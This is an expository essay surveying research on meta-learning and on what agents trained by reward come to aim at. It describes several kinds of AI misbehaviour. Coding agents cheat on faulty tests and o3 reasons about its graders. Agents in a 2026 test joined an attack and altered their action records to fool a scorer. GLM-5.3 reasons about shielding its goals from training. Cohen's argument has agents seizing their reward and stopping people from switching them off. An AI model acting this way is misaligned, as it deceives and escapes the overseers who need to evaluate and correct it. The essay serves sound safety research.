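The learning procedure inside the network can also differ from the one that trained it. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on machines with two linked arms, so that if one paid 75 per cent of the time, the other paid 25 per cent. A failure on one arm was therefore evidence for the other. Standard methods treat the arms as unrelated, but a network can learn to use the link because every machine in its training had it. This shortcut may lead to worse choices on machines without the link.

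### What the trained networks compute

A simpler task helps show why training can lead to sensible learning. Suppose a network has to predict coin flips, and each training sequence comes from a new coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Among the sequences that start with two heads and one tail, coins that favour heads are more common, and 60 per cent of these sequences continue with heads. Any other prediction scores worse on average, so training pushes the network towards 60 per cent.

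Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It starts with a probability for each possible coin and updates it after each flip. Nobody has to program the rule into the network. The mixture of training tasks acts as the prior, and a fully trained network makes the predictions that follow from it.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested how close real networks come to this ideal. They compared the networks with the Bayes-optimal agent, which gets the best possible average result for a given prior, on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed machines, all simple enough for the best strategy to be known. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agent on all 14 tasks. Networks from separate training runs behaved differently at first but converged on the same behaviour.

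Mikulik and colleagues also trained a second network to translate internal states between the trained network and the optimal agent, then checked whether the translated states led to the right outputs. Translating from the trained network to the optimal agent worked very well, but the reverse was less reliable, probably because the network stores details that the optimal agent discards. For the optimal agent, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are the same evidence, two heads and one tail, but the network may represent them differently.

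The match in behaviour is stronger evidence than the match in internal states. On the two-armed machines, even untrained networks had states that resembled the optimal agent's by one measure, because a large random network tends to give every history its own pattern of activity. The tasks were also very small, with 20 steps each. Mikulik and colleagues expect optimal behaviour only if the network can represent the best policy and training finds it, which is far from certain on harder tasks. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, likewise concluded from several small experiments that the activity of such networks works as a running belief about which task they face.

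### Training on random programs

If the mixture of training tasks acts as a prior, a broad enough mixture should produce a very general learner. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate AIXI's weighted mixture of all programs. They wrote a programming language with seven instructions, generated random programs in it, and trained networks to predict each program's output symbol by symbol. Every program ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols. A network trained on about 64 million outputs, with 128 sequences in each of 500,000 training rounds.

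Larger networks predicted better. After training only on program outputs, Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also became slightly more accurate on separate tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In another experiment, the largest Transformers matched the known optimal predictor for a simpler family of sequences. But when the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256, the Transformers failed, while an older kind of recurrent network did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal in the way the ideal predictor is.

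A network that is very close to the ideal predictor on average can still be far from it in a particular environment. Li and Teng (2026) calculated how far in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose a predictor copies the ideal one, except that after an opening sequence that occurs once in a million cases, it guesses the next 10,000 symbols at random. Its average loss rises by at most 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.01 bits per sequence, which a developer would hardly notice. But in an environment that always starts with this opening, the predictor guesses all 10,000 of those symbols at random.

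More generally, if a network's average loss exceeds the ideal by η and an environment has prior weight w, the extra error in that environment can be proportional to η/w, even though the extra error averaged over all environments is only proportional to η. Li and Teng proved that such failures are possible but did not show that trained networks have them. Even so, their result makes good average scores weaker evidence that a network will learn well in rare situations, such as at the top of a staircase.

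### Language models that see what gets accepted

A language model's context, the text it currently has as input, functions much like the activity of a recurrent network. It can hold a record of the model's actions and their results, and the model's next output depends on it. If the record includes scores, the model can in principle learn from reward while its weights stay fixed.

A large recent experiment tested something close to this, although the models mostly saw the outcomes of others' work rather than their own. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language models programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. A model could submit honest code anyway, report the fault, or break the instructions and cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected. Most of the experiments used the same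 OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The weights did not change during any of this. What the agents had learned also carried over to a new problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the effect disappeared when the conversation was removed, as one would expect if it was in the context.

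It is less clear that the agents were learning from reward. One result suggests they were. With the code unchanged, adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. But a learner that tracked only reward should avoid what had failed, and many agents didn't. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them also cheated, compared with 7 per cent of agents working alone in the earlier experiment.

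Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, or may supply a method that the agent would not otherwise have used. Neither explanation covers all the results. Of 68 single agents that read a sentence saying code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, but saw no cheat to copy, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence, which suggests that permission matters. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that having a method matters too, since a rejection gives no permission. Both could easily affect the same agent.

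The response also depended on the model. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent in GPT-4.1, but only from 17 to 58 per cent in another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. So a model's behaviour depends on both its weights and the evidence in its context about what succeeds, and training can make models respond to the same evidence very differently.

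### When a fixed habit is better

Learning isn't always better than an inherited habit. Suppose the better of the two arms stays the same throughout an agent's life but may change between generations. One agent inherits a habit of always pulling a particular arm. Another has to learn which arm is better, knowing only that one gives a point 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. In a life of five pulls, the learner scores 3.9 points on average, because it spends some early pulls on the worse arm. The habit scores an average of 4.5 points if it is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, so it beats the learner if it is right in more than about 85 per cent of generations. In a life of 100 pulls, the learner's early mistakes matter less, and the habit has to be right in more than 99 per cent of generations to beat it.

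A related process in biology, the Baldwin effect, has two steps. First, learning helps selection to find a good behaviour, as with Hinton and Nowlan's 20-bit strings. Second, once the behaviour is common, selection favours individuals that have it from birth and avoid the effort of learning it. *Evolution, Learning, and Instinct* adds that the second step requires a stable environment and an instinct that works more reliably than learning. If conditions change quickly, learning keeps its advantage.

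*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares networks with a similar case in fruit flies. In the 1950s the biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fly pupae to heat, and some developed wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred only from those flies, and eventually their descendants developed such wings without heat, so a response to the environment had become an inherited trait.

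Ku and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small Transformers. In one task, every character from a large set of alphabets had a hidden label, 0 or 1. Each prompt contained two labelled characters, followed by another example of one of them for the network to label. The network could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. The researchers varied how often the true labels changed during training and how often the labels in the prompt were correct. They tested which source the network relied on by giving it prompts with labels that conflicted with those in its current training environment.

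The networks relied on the prompt when the true labels kept changing and the prompts were accurate, and generally relied on their weights when the labels stayed the same. But if the prompts were always right, the networks kept using them even when the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that this is because using the context is easy for a Transformer, or because memorising over a thousand labels is hard. If a system can use its memory easily, a stable environment may therefore not be enough to make it rely on its weights instead.

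### Changing the reward with the weights frozen

These experiments suggest a way to check whether a finished system is still learning. A tester freezes the weights, lets the system settle into its usual behaviour, then changes only which actions bring reward. If the behaviour follows the reward, something in the system is still learning, and if it doesn't, the system may have only a fixed habit. For the charger robot, the tester would move the charger but not the lamp, and run the robot long enough for it to find the new corner and return there.

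When behaviour does follow, the next step is to find out which cue it followed. The robot's battery level rises when it docks, so it could learn the charger's new position from the battery without observing the reward. Hiding the reward input, as Wang and colleagues did, separates the two possibilities. If the robot still adapts, it is using another cue. Clearing the system's memory shows where the learning was stored. If a language model returns to its old behaviour in a fresh conversation, the learning was in its context, as it was for most of Vaid's agents. Changing the labels on past work, but not the work itself, shows whether the model responds to the outcome or just copies the example.

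A system can fail the check and still be a good learner. Suppose a network is trained on machines whose arms never swap. After 50 pulls of an arm that pays 90 per cent of the time, it has seen about 45 wins and 5 failures. If the arms then swap, an ideal learner with this training would treat the first failures as bad luck, and it would need about 50 more pulls before the evidence favoured neither arm. Testers who watched only ten pulls would wrongly conclude that it had stopped learning. They can avoid this mistake by clearing the memory before changing the reward, or by running a much longer test.

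The result may also apply only to the tested version of the network. In the character task with stable labels, the networks of Ku and colleagues relied on the prompt early in training and gradually shifted to relying on their weights. In another task, continuing a wave from a few points, some networks shifted from their weights to the prompt. A developer who trains a model further therefore has to repeat the check. Passing it shows that the system uses reward as information, but not whether it also aims at reward.

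## What selection for a high score says about an agent's aims

A network that training kept because it scored well may aim to score well, but its selection doesn't prove that it does. Selection acts on what an agent does, and agents with quite different aims may behave identically throughout training.

### Three robots with the same record

Suppose the charger robot trains in a room where the lamp always hangs above the charger and docking always earns a point. One network heads for the lamp. Another aims to reach the charger and uses the lamp only to find it. A third receives the reward as an input and does whatever it predicts will raise that number. All three drive to the same corner and get the same score.

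Suppose also that, of the networks training might produce, 60 per cent are lamp-seekers, 30 per cent are charger-seekers and 10 per cent are reward-seekers. Selecting for high scores does not change these proportions. If the engineers add episodes with the lamp in a different corner, the lamp-seekers fail and drop out, leaving 75 per cent charger-seekers and 25 per cent reward-seekers. The ratio of charger-seekers to reward-seekers is still 3 to 1, because they behaved alike in the new episodes too. Only an episode in which the robot could get the reward without docking would separate them.

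Scores are therefore evidence about an agent's aims only where different aims lead to different scores. Where they lead to the same score, the agent's likely aims depend on which aims training tends to produce, and we can't learn that from the score.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the goals consistent with the rewards in training. It assumes that the agent has learned one of these goals and then faces a new choice between shutting down and carrying on. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. For example, suppose carrying on lets the agent reach any one of three rooms, and its goal ranks the rooms and shutdown in a random order because training didn't determine the ranking. Shutdown then has only a one in four chance of ranking first. So it is sometimes possible to predict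 what an agent will do without knowing its aim, but the prediction depends on how likely each goal is, and it doesn't require the agent to want reward.

### What reward does to a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against inferring an agent's aims from what it was selected for. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. By this definition, a robot that would rather touch the sensor's wire for reward than dock without reward is a reward optimiser, even if nothing inside it explicitly represents reward.

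Turner starts from the fact that reward in a policy gradient reinforces the actions the agent took. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the parts of the network that the agent uses to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The agent may later work out what the button does and consider pressing it. But pressing it would only make the agent more inclined to press it again. Training has given the agent no reason to want that, because it has so far reinforced the agent's thoughts about rubbish, not about the button.

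Turner accepts that training selects for high reward, but says it selects equally strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, selection favours reaching the goal just as much. If the goal is also the only red object, selection favours reaching red objects too. Training could reinforce an agent's early thoughts about reward, but it could just as well reinforce early thoughts about blue walls in an agent that works in a blue room. Turner also cites the example of evolution and humans.

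Turner adds that an agent with some other aim has a reason not to press the button. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it can foresee that pressing the button would gradually make it care about pressing the button, and then less rubbish would end up in the bin. He thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

Some learning methods are proven to eventually reach the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner argues that real agents don't meet the conditions of these proofs, which might otherwise seem to support the opposite conclusion. An agent that kept passing value estimates back from one situation to the one before would eventually travel across the world to take a drug if it were rewarding enough. But a real agent cannot explore everything, because one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

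In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the environment to plan. AIXI is an exception to his claim because its formula explicitly maximises reward, but he doesn't think systems trained by reinforcement learning become more like AIXI as they improve.

In a later discussion, Turner described the exception more generally, saying that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search for the actions that do best by an explicit reward criterion. He didn't think this applied to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which combines search with a trained network's judgement of positions. A critic thought it did, since the program plans through simulated games and its criterion is winning. The critic added that AlphaZero would still be a planner if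 an evolution strategy had trained its network. Both looked at how the finished system chooses its actions, which the name of the training method doesn't reveal.

### Not necessarily, but possibly

Paul Christiano objected to Turner's essay. He argued that an agent that understands the world well and chooses the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to score higher than one that tries to do the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking agent over time.

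How strongly selection favours a reward-seeking agent depends on how often it can get more reward by doing something other than the task. Suppose docking earns the charger robot 1 point, but in one episode out of a hundred it can reach the sensor's wire and get 5 points instead. A reward-seeking robot then averages 1.04 points per episode, while one that only wants to dock averages 1. Over a long training run, this small but steady advantage may be enough to favour the reward-seeking robot. But a policy gradient can reinforce only what the robot actually does, so if the robot never touches the wire, the extra points have no effect on its weights. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for agents that already think about reward when such an opportunity comes up.

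Language models may well be such agents. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, some of which is about tests, graders and reward. In 2022 Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed this case. In 2025 he added that he had not realised this earlier training would make thoughts about reward available so soon. He wrote that reinforcement learning may well strengthen these thoughts, but he regards this as a question for experiments.

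Variety in the training tasks could have a similar effect, as Turner acknowledged in the original essay. If a model trains on both mazes and sonnets, only the mazes reinforce skill at mazes, while both may reinforce a habit of working out what earns reward. One could object that this habit is a very small part of a good policy. The model still has to know how to solve a maze, so wanting reward doesn't save it much learning.

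Byrnes, who criticised the comparison between evolution and building AI, thinks people should separate the claim that a model trained on some reward will not necessarily want that reward from the claim that it cannot want it. He thinks nearly everyone accepts the first claim and rejects the second, and that humans are enough to show the first is true and the second is false. Most people don't try to maximise their number of descendants, but somebody almost certainly does.

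Neither statement gives a probability. When asked how likely a trained model is to fail catastrophically at what its reward was meant to promote, Byrnes declines to answer without knowing more about the learning algorithm. He also warns that an aim that closely matches the reward in training may diverge from it once the agent is powerful enough to create situations unlike any it trained on.

This is compatible with much of what Turner says, because Turner agrees that reward can become an agent's aim. They leave open how often that happens under a particular kind of training.

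### Sorting the aims that survive

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offer a way to list the possibilities. They look at "cognitive patterns", the pieces of an AI's thinking that drive its actions, and ask whether the actions each pattern causes during training help it survive training. The patterns whose actions do the most to get them selected are the most likely to influence the model that people end up using.

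A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, sorts the main candidates into three groups. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something closely tied to selection, such as reward. Schemers want to be selected because that would give them the power to achieve some other long-term goal. Kludges are collections of separate aims that happened to score well in training, such as pleasing the user or writing code that works only for the test cases.

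Suppose a coding model can pass its tests by hard-coding the expected answers. A fitness-seeker does this because passing brings reward, a schemer because a low score might lead to changes in its weights before deployment, and a kludge because training made it inclined to hard-code answers. All three cheat in the same way, so an engineer can't tell them apart by looking only at the code.

The models could behave very differently after release. The kludge may go on writing code that only looks correct, but according to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, it is unlikely to competently pursue a wholly new strategy. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, which could include manipulating people. A schemer might disable oversight or try to influence the aims of future models. A developer who knows only that a model cheats on tests therefore can't tell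 which of these dangers to prepare for.

Reward-seekers can also differ in when they want reward. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* considers models that care about reward in the current episode most likely, because reinforcement learning favours them. But it also gives a moderate chance to models that care about reward after the episode ends and protect that goal from training by behaving as training requires.

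The follow-up post acknowledges that Mallen and Shlegeris's model leaves out a good deal. An AI may reflect on its aims and change them, and this might matter more than selection did. Much of human motivation comes from culture, and the aims of AIs may likewise change after release once they have better memories and communicate more with one another. The claim that all three groups behave alike also assumes there is only one best way to behave in training.

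### Evolved agents that exploited their tests

Some agents exploit a score without having any aim at all. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, collects examples from researchers who work with evolution. In one, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving over land and selected them for speed. Some evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over, because falling briefly gave them a high speed.

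Another example looks much more like cunning. Charles Ofria was evolving small programs that copied themselves, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The programs still got faster, because they had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying during the test. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the usual ones, programs evolved that sped up their copying only some of the time, so they sometimes passed the test.

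These short programs had no idea of a test or of Ofria, though we would call the same behaviour deceit in a person. Some mutants happened to respond to the test inputs by not copying, and Ofria's rule removed their competitors. Behaviour that appears to be directed at a test is therefore weak evidence of an aim, at least in agents this simple. But learning that an agent lacks the aim is not very reassuring, since Ofria's test failed anyway.

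Lehman's *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) examines how the accidents that worry AI safety researchers can arise with evolutionary methods. For example, an evolved robot controller may exploit an error in its score or do damage that the score doesn't count, just as a controller trained by reinforcement learning may.

In experiments on reward tampering, Mathias Nilsen (2021) tested whether evolutionary algorithms could find agents that did the intended task when other agents could get reward by bypassing it. Success depended heavily on preserving variety in the population, and the algorithms that searched for varied behaviour did best. This makes sense, because an algorithm that keeps only the top scorers will discard the agents that do the intended task as soon as a tampering agent outscores them. But variety only gives the experimenter more agents to choose from, and the experimenter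 still has to identify the ones that do the intended task by something other than their scores.

### The coin at the end of the level

Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning can score highly without aiming at what the score rewards. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the trained agent often ran past it to the end.

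Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent still jumped over obstacles well, but it used that skill to pursue something other than what had earned it reward. Like the lamp-seeking robot, it performed well until somebody separated two things that had always gone together. Moving the coin in even a small share of training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it.

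The experiment confirms Byrnes's first statement, that a trained agent will not necessarily want what it was rewarded for. It is weaker evidence about capable systems, because the CoinRun agent was arguably too simple to understand the reward and so could not aim at it, whereas a language model that knows what a grader is could.

### Models that wonder how they are graded

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers a kind of evidence Sims and Ofria never had. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied how this reasoning changed during a stage of training for OpenAI's model o3 that used reinforcement learning to make it more capable and came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how somebody might be scoring or monitoring it, when that reasoning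 goes beyond the scenario it has been given. For example, a model that has to falsify a log might reason about whether a hidden program is checking its answer for certain words.

Metagaming increased during this training, both in tests of ability and in tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend (alignment). In the alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it had not trained on such tests. It also searched its surroundings more often for the grader it assumed was there. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the log task metagaming became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

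In one test, the model answered questions after learning that a high score would stop its deployment. During training, it became much more likely to reason about being evaluated. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no such increase when they reversed the rule so that a low score would stop deployment. The model's reasoning therefore depended on what the result would mean for it, not just on being in a test.

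But a model can reason about a grader without aiming to please it. The model was sometimes wrong about what the test rewarded, and in another test it ended up misbehaving about as much as it had at the start, despite reasoning far more about rewards. By the time OpenAI released o3, metagaming in the log task had dropped from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its other reasons.

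### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test would change the model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed one at Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, together with OpenAI. They take two copies of a model and train each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. The first copy reads that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy reads the reverse. Both then write code, and the researchers calculate

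grader gap = (how often the first copy uses comprehensions) − (how often the second copy does)

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model followed the company's leadership instead, the gap would be negative, and if it ignored both, close to zero.

The two authorities have to disagree because a single belief would leave too many possible explanations for the model's behavior. A model that reads that graders like comprehensions may use them because it assumes its users like them too, or just because it has read so much about them.

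Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gap stayed small when neither authority was a grader, for example when the two were the user and OpenAI's leadership, so training had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

The researchers also tested honesty this way. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish without it. The late version's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more than the early version's did. The researchers conclude that such a model might keep promises only because it thinks somebody is grading its honesty.

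The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. When the researchers themselves trained models to please a particular authority, the gaps in a test with short programming tasks favoured that authority.

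*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the accompanying paper, defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour causally depends on its beliefs about what graders prefer. This is broader than Turner's definition, because a model that follows its grader's preferences about loops might not be willing to sacrifice its task for reward. The honesty test is closer to his definition because it puts reward in conflict with something the model ought to do.

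A large gap counts against the explanation that the model just has a fixed habit of hard-coding test answers, because reading about which loops a grader prefers should not affect that habit. But a fitness-seeker and a schemer could both produce the gap. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The results support Turner's later suspicion that reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that a language model already has.

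### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test began communicating without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company's systems. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research read the agents' messages and reasoning to find out why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the test's scorer worked than for answers.

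Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours, the group found a way to work out the secret code that each agent had to submit. But they had read a research paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the code straight away. Instead, they spent days trying to understand and fool a scorer they had largely imagined.

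The agents acted on their beliefs about how this particular scorer would judge their work, even when those beliefs were wrong. The beliefs would have mattered much less if the agents had only been repeating whatever had worked before. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people. When they altered the records of their own actions, the reasoning that the investigators saw was about fooling the automatic scorer.

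According to METR, some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group, so it would be too simple to say that each agent wanted the highest score for itself. Some of these agents already thought the scorer would disqualify them, and agents looking for volunteers used that belief to persuade them. An agent in that position has little score left to lose, but it still has no obvious selfish reason to help. The investigators also noticed a general inclination to help other agents.

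The agents tried hard to hide their actions but not their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read both. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, and METR suggests that the agents may therefore have learned in training to ignore the possibility of a scorer reading it. METR also considers other explanations.

The investigators relied on what the agents wrote, and had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The agents may have wanted a high score, or they may have wanted to finish the assigned task and treated a passing score as the only way left to do it. These two aims lead to much the same behaviour when the task can't be completed honestly. To separate them, investigators could give similar agents a task that is possible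 but adds nothing to their score, alongside an easy way to earn the score without doing the task.

### A model that considers what training will do to it

An agent can also reason about how a reward will change its weights. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports such reasoning in the language model GLM-5.3. Højmark and Newman found it in records of ordinary tests at Apollo Research. They had not tried to provoke it, and the tests where it appeared did not mention training. The model sometimes considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations, and used this in deciding what to do.

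Turner's rubbish-collecting agent reasons similarly when it leaves the button alone. In both cases the agent treats reward as something that will change it, and decides whether it wants the change. An agent that cared only about reward in the current episode would have no reason to think this way, because the change comes too late to affect that reward. The examples therefore suggest that GLM-5.3 sometimes gives weight to something beyond the episode, or at least reasons as if it did.

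They don't show that this consideration determines the model's behaviour in general. Højmark and Newman say the model reasons this way occasionally, and their examples come from tests, where the model could only guess that training would follow. As with o3, the reasoning it writes may not determine its actions.

In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model appeared to believe that it was protecting the goals its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training, to keep training from changing those goals, and then pursue them after release. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, training that rewards attention to the grader may also teach a model to hide its aims during training. They want developers to search for such reasoning throughout training,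 because a model that has learned to protect its goals could already look well behaved by the time anyone tests the finished version.

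## What an agent that learns about its reward will aim at

Agents with different aims can earn the same score, so another way to predict an agent's aims is to ask what it would conclude if it investigated where its reward comes from. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a very capable agent that did this would probably try to take control of the reward, even if its designers had chosen exactly the right thing to reward.

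### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

On Hear This Idea, Cohen explained the argument with an imaginary box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always right, so a badly chosen score can't be the cause of what follows. The designers want an AI to raise this number, so they point a camera at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody has a complete model of the world to give the agent, so it has to learn from experience which actions raise the reward.

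Before long, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Under the box hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box, and under the camera hypothesis, it equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, these numbers are the same, so more data of this kind will fit both hypotheses equally well. To tell them apart, the agent needs the numbers to differ, which it can arrange by holding a card with another number in front of the lens.

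In this experiment, the agent will receive the number on the card as its reward, because the program receives whatever the camera picks up. That result refutes the box hypothesis. If the agent then tampered with the wire between the camera and the computer, it would arrive at a hypothesis that places the source of reward even closer to its own program and further from the state of the world. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate a message from what the message is about. If we send a large reward to show that we are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied us, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

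An agent that believes the camera hypothesis does best by keeping a high number in front of the camera for as long as possible. People would take the card away or switch the agent off, so the agent would need to stop them. It could also always make its reward a little more secure, so it would never be finished. For example, Cohen says it could build a defence against comets, using energy that people need to grow food. The interviewers asked whether the agent could instead alter the reward in its own memory. Cohen replied that people could still switch off the computer, so the agent would need to control its surroundings anyway.

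The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so seeks information that is worth more than it costs.
- It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias against the camera hypothesis.
- It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
- Its possible actions are varied enough that some sequence of them would give it lasting control of its reward.
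- It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen thinks other AIs would be unreliable guards against such an agent if they too wanted reward, because the agent could offer them the highest possible reward forever in return for staying out of its way.

### When a test pays for itself

Whether the agent runs the experiment depends on its probabilities and on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it gives the box hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and the camera hypothesis 0.2. Normal work earns a reward of 0.5 per step under either hypothesis. Interfering with the camera earns 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is true and 0 if it isn't.

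If the agent had to choose one of these for good, interfering would be worth only 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 per step, and it would keep working. But it can also interfere for a single step and see what happens. That step earns 0.2 on average instead of 0.5, so the test costs 0.3. Afterwards, the agent expects to go back to work with probability 0.8 and to go on interfering with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 per step. The test therefore gains 0.1 for each later step. Over N steps in all, testing first is better if

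0.2 + 0.6(N − 1) > 0.5N

which is true when N is more than 4. With exactly four steps, both plans earn 2 points on average. With five, testing earns 2.6 and working 2.5, and with a hundred, the figures are 59.6 and 50.

With these payoffs, the number of steps at which the agent breaks even equals the odds against the camera hypothesis. At odds of 4 to 1, that is four steps. At a million to one, it is a million steps, which would take 28 hours for an agent that makes ten decisions a second. An agent with a long life may therefore find it worthwhile to test even a very unlikely hypothesis. In Cohen's example of the opposite case, one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards, so it shouldn't bother with a test.

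The assumption about bias can fail, and Cohen thinks it does for an agent that only plays chess. For that agent, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is much simpler than one that includes the Earth, a computer on it and a program that decides who has won. An agent that does useful work in the real world has to know about computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

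One of the interviewers suggested holding cards in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. If the designers marked those rewards by pressing a button, the agent could adopt the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. This is a little more complicated than the original camera hypothesis but fits the data just as well. Cohen wants to know whether designers could use such tricks to make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it. If each extra bit of complexity halves a hypothesis's weight, as it does for AIXI, 18 extra bits would lengthen the odds against the camera hypothesis from 4 to 1 to about a million to 1.

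The agent must also be able to run the test without losing much reward, and the main danger may be getting caught. If there is a one-in-six chance that people notice the test and switch the agent off for good, the 0.6 points that the agent expects from each later step fall to 0.5, which is no better than working. At that risk or above, the test isn't worthwhile however long the agent expects to live. Cohen expects that a brilliant agent could usually find a test that loses it little reward, but that depends on what the agent can do and how closely people are watching.

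AIXI considers every computable environment, so it cannot overlook the camera hypothesis. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) expect AIXI to become convinced that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. If some plan would let it take over the world and set its own reward, it would find that plan and carry it out. An AIXI with one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors is an exception, because it expects permanent zero reward for any departure from its routine and so will never run the test.

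### Agents that don't compare hypotheses

Cohen argues that the argument applies to neural networks as well as idealised agents. A network need not contain a list of hypotheses with probabilities attached, but it has to do something equivalent in a forward pass, the computation that leads from its input to its output, if it is to succeed at tasks where it must first find out what earns reward. The small networks studied by Mikulik and colleagues support this, since they behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian learners. But those networks only had to find out which arm gave more reward, not whether the reward came from the arm or from the wire that transmitted it.

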